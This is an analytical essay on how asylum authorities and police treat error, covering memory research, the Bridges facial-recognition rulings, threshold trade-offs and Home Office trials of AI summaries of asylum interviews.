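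But officials have a lot of discretion in applying these rules. Under the directive on who qualifies for protection, for example, an applicant may not need documents to support every statement if she has made a genuine effort, her account is coherent and plausible, and she is generally credible. A mistake about a date can make her seem less credible, so she may lose the benefit of a rule meant for people who cannot prove everything. A more defensible version of Aradau and Perret's claim would be that migrants can make errors, but someone else decides whether they have made one.

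Research on memory suggests that officials should often decide in asylum seekers' favour. In a 2002 study in the *British Medical Journal*, the psychologists Jane Herlihy and Peter Scragg and the psychiatrist Stuart Turner interviewed 39 refugees in Britain, 27 from Kosovo and 12 from Bosnia. They asked each refugee twice, weeks or months apart, about one traumatic event and one non-traumatic event. The refugees already had permission to stay, so they had little reason to invent anything. Their accounts of the same event still often differed, especially in peripheral details. Among refugees with severe post-traumatic stress, the accounts differed more when the interviews were further apart.

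The study was small and included no group of people known to be lying, so officials cannot use it to estimate how likely an inconsistent applicant is to be dishonest. It does show that inconsistency alone is poor evidence of dishonesty. Bilali's interviews stretched over almost three years, so some contradictions in his account of his detention would have been unsurprising even if the account was true. The difference between leaving the camp in 1995 and being locked up there until 2003 is harder to attribute to ordinary forgetting. Either Bilali's account or the authorities' information was badly wrong on this point.

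## What political use can be made of error, here and in Aradau's other work?

Near the end of their article, Aradau and Perret suggest that migrants could make political use of their argument by claiming the right to make mistakes. They write that the Latin proverb "to err is human" does not apply to all humans at the border. Extending the right to err to migrants "could be a claim to equal humanity and political capacity". The claim would let asylum seekers admit a mistake and still expect others to listen to them, as officials do.

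Aradau and Perret give the idea only a few sentences and call it partial. It would also have to undo the belief that asylum decisions are objective and almost scientific. Presumably they worry that an error is a departure from a correct answer, so anyone who claims to have made one accepts that officials can judge what the correct answer is. But it is hard to see how an applicant could claim an error and challenge that belief at the same time. Someone who says she gave the wrong year usually wants the official to believe that there is a right year and to write it down, so she weakens her own correction if she also attacks the idea of objective facts.

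### Would a right to correct data be enough?

EU law already gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, including data in Eurodac. In a 2025 case from Hungary, the EU's Court of Justice applied this right to an asylum register. The Hungarian authorities had recognised an Iranian trans man as a refugee because of his gender identity, but had registered him as female. They refused to change the entry because he had not provided proof of surgery. The Court held that the authorities had to correct inaccurate data and could ask for relevant evidence, but not for proof of surgery.

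The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency reported in 2018 that people rarely asked to see or correct their data in EU databases. Many did not know that they could, and those who knew faced language barriers and a shortage of specialised lawyers.

Even if more people used it, the right would do little for someone who had made the mistake herself. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled on an Irish trainee accountant's request for access to his exam script. It held that the script was his personal data, but that he could not use data protection law to correct his wrong answers, because the purpose of the script was to show what he had known at the time. Similarly, if an asylum applicant says 2003 in her interview when she means 2004, a transcript that reads 2003 is accurate. She can ask to add a correction, but an official will decide whether to believe it.

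Aradau and Perret's proposal could change the assumption officials start from. Caseworkers might treat a discrepancy as a mistake unless they had a specific reason to suspect deceit, and a prompt correction might not count against the applicant's credibility. Some liars would benefit, but EASO already tolerates its interviewers' minor errors in much the same way.

Being allowed an honest mistake would help applicants whose claims fail because officials think they are lying, but not those who lose for other reasons. In the Bilali case, the judges accepted that Bilali had not misled anyone, and he still lost his protection.

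### From taming error to optimising it

With Tobias Blanke of the University of Amsterdam, Aradau had already written about the political use of error in a different setting, police surveillance. *Algorithmic Surveillance and the Political Life of Error* (2021) compares facial recognition with nineteenth-century methods of identifying people.

Alphonse Bertillon, a French police official and one of the founders of police biometrics, measured suspects' bodies so that the police could recognise people who hid their identities. Repeated measurements of the same arm never agree exactly, so he set a permitted difference for each measurement and trained operators to stay within it. He also listed cheating and ill will as sources of error. Aradau and Perret would class cheating with fakes, so Bertillon did not separate errors from fakes as clearly as they do.

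The English scientist and eugenicist Francis Galton objected that Bertillon ignored the connections between body measurements. Suppose one man in ten matches a suspect's height and one in ten matches his arm length. If height and arm length were unrelated, one man in a hundred would match on both. But tall men tend to have long arms, so the real figure is higher, and so is the risk of identifying the wrong man.

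Galton preferred fingerprints and thought the chance of a mistake with them was negligible, although he had to specify the ink, the card and the lens to keep it that low. In a letter to *The Times* in 1888, he justified fingerprinting in India partly by "the prevalence of false witnesses" among its people. The letter links colonial rule to the suspicion of faking more directly than anything in the 2022 article does.

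Aradau and Blanke say that Bertillon and Galton tried to "tame" error by keeping it within acceptable bounds, while machine learning "optimises" it. To train a facial recognition system, engineers give it a very large set of labelled photographs, measure how far its answers are from the labels, adjust it to reduce the difference, and repeat this many times. The system learns from its errors, and any that remain are a reason to collect more data. This is awkward for critics of facial recognition. After they pointed out that it worked badly on darker-skinned people, companies set out to collect more images of faces in Africa and Asia. Chinese companies also used images from the surveillance of Uyghurs.

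Optimising also involves choosing which errors to accept. A facial recognition system scores how similar two faces are and reports a match when the score is above a threshold set by the user. Suppose the police scan 100,000 people, of whom 10 are wanted. With a low threshold, the system finds 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags about 100 other people, while with a higher threshold it finds 7 and wrongly flags about 10.

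Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one catches two more wanted people and exposes about 90 more innocent people to being stopped. Neither threshold is the correct one, because whether the change is justified depends on what the two have done and what happens to the 90. Engineers cannot settle that by improving the software. A better system would find more wanted people for the same number of false alerts, but somebody would still have to choose a threshold.

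The example also explains why the police and their critics can quote very different figures. With the loose threshold, the system wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of innocent passers-by, but about 92 per cent of its alerts are wrong because innocent people far outnumber wanted ones. The campaign group Big Brother Watch was measuring the share of alerts that were wrong when it reported in 2018 that police facial recognition was wrong nine times out of ten.

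Aradau and Blanke use "optimising" both for training a system and for choosing which errors to accept, which makes the break with the nineteenth century look sharper than it was. Learning automatically from errors is new, but Bertillon already had to trade one kind of error for another when he decided how much two measurements could differ before he treated them as belonging to different men. Users can now change this threshold much more easily. Anil Jain, a computer scientist whose expert evidence Aradau and Blanke quote, explained that most systems let users do so themselves.

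### What did the courts say about error in the Bridges case?

Jain gave his evidence for Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff who challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. The force used the system at about 50 public events between May 2017 and April 2019 and may have scanned some 500,000 faces. Bridges said its cameras had filmed him twice, once near a police van on a shopping street and once at a defence exhibition. On the shopping street, the system produced ten possible matches, two of them wrong.

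In *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* (2019), two High Court judges dismissed Bridges's claim. He had argued, among other things, that the police had not considered whether the software made more mistakes with women and people from ethnic minorities. British public authorities must by law give "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The judges thought this argument had "an air of unreality", because there was no firm evidence that the software discriminated. They also relied on a human failsafe, since the police did not act on a match until an officer had looked at the two faces and agreed.

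The judges assumed that machines make mistakes and that trained officials catch them, an attitude Aradau and Perret later found in EASO. They also counted it in the police's favour that the force was still learning. When Bridges criticised the legal framework, the judges replied that the force could improve its policies during the trial period, and that the likelihood of improvement was "not evidence of present deficiency".

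A year later, in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal disagreed with the lower court about the equality duty. The judges pointed out that humans also misidentify people, which is why judges in criminal trials have to warn juries that eyewitnesses can be mistaken. In any case, having an officer check each match does not show the force whether its software is biased.

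They also rejected the force's statistics. A police officer, Dominic Edgell, had reviewed 290 alerts and found 208 were false. Of the alerts for women, 82 per cent were false, compared with 66 per cent for men. He attributed much of the difference to two women on the watchlist whose generic features often matched other people's. He found no ethnic bias, since 98 per cent of the people correctly matched and 98.5 per cent of those wrongly matched were "white north European".

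The judges replied that these percentages could not show whether the software was biased, because nobody knew how many women or members of ethnic minorities had walked past the cameras. If 5 per cent of the crowd had not been white, for example, 1.5 per cent of the false alerts would be less than their share, but if only 0.5 per cent had not been white, it would be three times their share. The police could not find out because they deleted the data of people who did not match, which protected privacy but also removed the evidence of bias.

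Bridges had not proved that the software was biased, but the Court of Appeal held that he did not need to, because the police had a duty to find out and had never tried. The manufacturer would not release details of its training data for commercial reasons, which the judges thought understandable but no excuse for the police. The force was still trialling the software, but the judges said that, if anything, it was more important to get the information before or during a trial.

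### Are error rates a weak basis for opposing surveillance?

Aradau and Blanke argue that criticism focused on high error rates will weaken, because engineers can recalibrate errors and reduce bias, and each improvement answers part of the objection. Critics should therefore also ask who decides how much error is acceptable, and for what purpose. Big Brother Watch had seen this problem when it told Parliament that live facial recognition would remain too great a risk to civil liberties even if it became more accurate.

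Recent figures support them. The Metropolitan Police reported that between September 2024 and September 2025 its cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced ten false alerts. It is hard to argue for a ban on the basis of ten mistakes. But eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. Ten cases are too few to show that the software is biased, and the pattern may partly reflect where the police put the cameras. If they scan some neighbourhoods more than others, the residents will get more of the false alerts even from software that treats everyone alike, and an overall error rate won't show this.

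The Court of Appeal also found for Bridges on a ground unrelated to accuracy. Officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, so the interference with his privacy was not "in accordance with the law". Better software would not have fixed this. Aradau and Blanke do not discuss that part of the ruling, although it is the best support for their view that critics need arguments besides error.

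The part about the equality duty is harder for them. Objections to error had some effect here, even though nobody knew the error rates for different groups. Error was a reason to demand information, whether or not the rates were high. But the police could meet that demand by testing the software. South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police commissioned a test from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. In 2023 it found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups or between men and women at stricter thresholds, although looser ones produced more false matches for Black people. The police have since cited the test to defend using the technology more widely.

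So Aradau and Blanke were largely right about where the argument would lead. Their critics could fairly reply that the public now knows at which thresholds the bias appears, and can object if a force uses one.

The ruling also suggests that asylum seekers could make better political use of error than Aradau and Perret propose, by demanding that authorities investigate their own mistakes. This demand does not require any individual applicant to prove that she is honest. EASO answered the complaint about its interviews by saying the NGO had not shown a systemic problem. Under a duty like the British one in the Bridges case, which does not bind EU agencies, that answer would not have been enough, because EASO would have had to find out for itself whether its errors fell more heavily on some groups.

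### AI summaries of asylum interviews

A recent British experiment brings together the machine's errors and the asylum seeker's credibility. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes tests of two tools, one that summarises asylum interview transcripts and one that searches for and summarises country policy information. According to a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, technical specialists checked every interview summary before caseworkers used it and removed 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete. Even then, 23 per cent of users were not fully confident in the summaries they received.

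Removing the bad summaries was sensible, but it meant the test could not show whether caseworkers would have noticed them. In April 2026 the Home Office minister Alex Norris was asked how the department would keep faulty summaries from reaching caseworkers. He replied that there was a "human in the loop" and that caseworkers could not use the tool to decide a claim (Norris 2026, *Asylum*). This safeguard resembles the human failsafe in the Bridges case and has a similar weakness. A caseworker who relies on the summary to save time may not read the transcript closely enough to see what is missing.

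The consequences could fit Aradau and Perret's argument very well. Suppose a software-generated summary leaves out an applicant's explanation of why she returned home for a month. The caseworker sees only that she went back to the country she says she fled, and doubts her. She comes under suspicion because of the software's error, and she may never learn that a summary existed.

The overall rate of 9 per cent does not show much about who bears this risk. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) raises the question of how the errors were distributed by nationality and language. This matters because an interview conducted through an interpreter, or an account told out of order, might be harder to summarise. The Home Office has the same equality duty as the police, although the law relaxes part of it for immigration decisions. According to a legal opinion reported by EIN,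 an immigration law information service, both tools write new text for the decision-maker to consider, rather than just indexing the original. The lawyers think applicants could challenge decisions in which officials used the tools.

### "How is error?"

Aradau (2025) returns to the subject in *Error*, a short handbook entry on policing and digital technology. She proposes that researchers ask "how is error?" instead of "what is error?", meaning that they should study which errors authorities look for, how those authorities rank them and how other people contest them. This is close to the method of the 2022 article, but it leads her to a different view of who can be in error.

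In the 2022 paper, only experts, not migrants, could make errors. In the handbook entry, a person can also *be* an error. Aradau traces this idea to the Belgian mathematician Adolphe Quetelet. Astronomers knew that repeated measurements of a star's position scatter around the true one. Quetelet applied this pattern to people, treating the average man as the true position and everyone else as a flawed copy. Aradau finds a modern version in Aadhaar, India's system of identity numbers based on biometric data, where people whose fingerprints are damaged or unreadable become "errors". Once databases are connected, a refusal in one place can lead to refusals in others.

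This improves on the claim that migrants are excluded from error. An asylum seeker with worn fingertips is included, but as a fault in the data rather than as someone who has made a mistake and can correct it. It also makes the proposal that migrants claim error look riskier, since officials who already see them as defective records might accept the word "error" without understanding what migrants mean by it. Aradau does not take up the proposal in the entry.

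Another of her examples counts against the 2022 article, which concluded that fakes "cannot be extended to experts". In the 1980s, the British government planned to use lie detectors on staff at GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency. Their union said that the test wrongly cleared one in four guilty people and wrongly accused half of the innocent. In a staff of 1,000 with four spies, it would catch three spies and accuse 498 innocent colleagues. The staff were trusted experts, but their employer still wanted to test them for deceit. They also had a union that used the error rates to oppose the test, and few asylum seekers have a union.

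Aradau concludes that critics cannot challenge error in the name of accuracy or truth, because biometric systems will always be imperfect and their categories are partly social. This goes too far, since the union's argument and much of the evidence for Bridges were about accuracy. Critics cannot settle whether a government should use a technology by arguing about accuracy, but they can show that its officials do not know what they say they know.

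Perret has also applied the idea of non-knowledge to the design of border technology, rather than its use. *Violent Ends for Violent Devices* (Perret 2024) follows border security projects that the EU funded under its Seventh Framework Programme for research, which ran from 2007 to 2013. Some appeared to end abruptly when the money ran out, while others led to devices that she considers violent. She argues that even the projects that seemed to produce nothing helped prepare the way for such devices and obscured this outcome.

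Perret relies here on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu instead of Foucault, especially his concept of "symbolic violence", a form of domination that people accept because it seems natural to them. This takes her back towards the kind of ignorance that she and Aradau wanted to get beyond in their 2022 article, in which somebody hides something or fails to acknowledge it. That kind of ignorance suits her subject, since researchers who never ask how a border guard will use their device are not making an error that a form could record. But her argument about abandoned projects needs careful evidence. If finished and cancelled devices both count as achieving violent ends, she has to show what the cancelled project passed on, such as a prototype, a patent or a team that went on to build something else.
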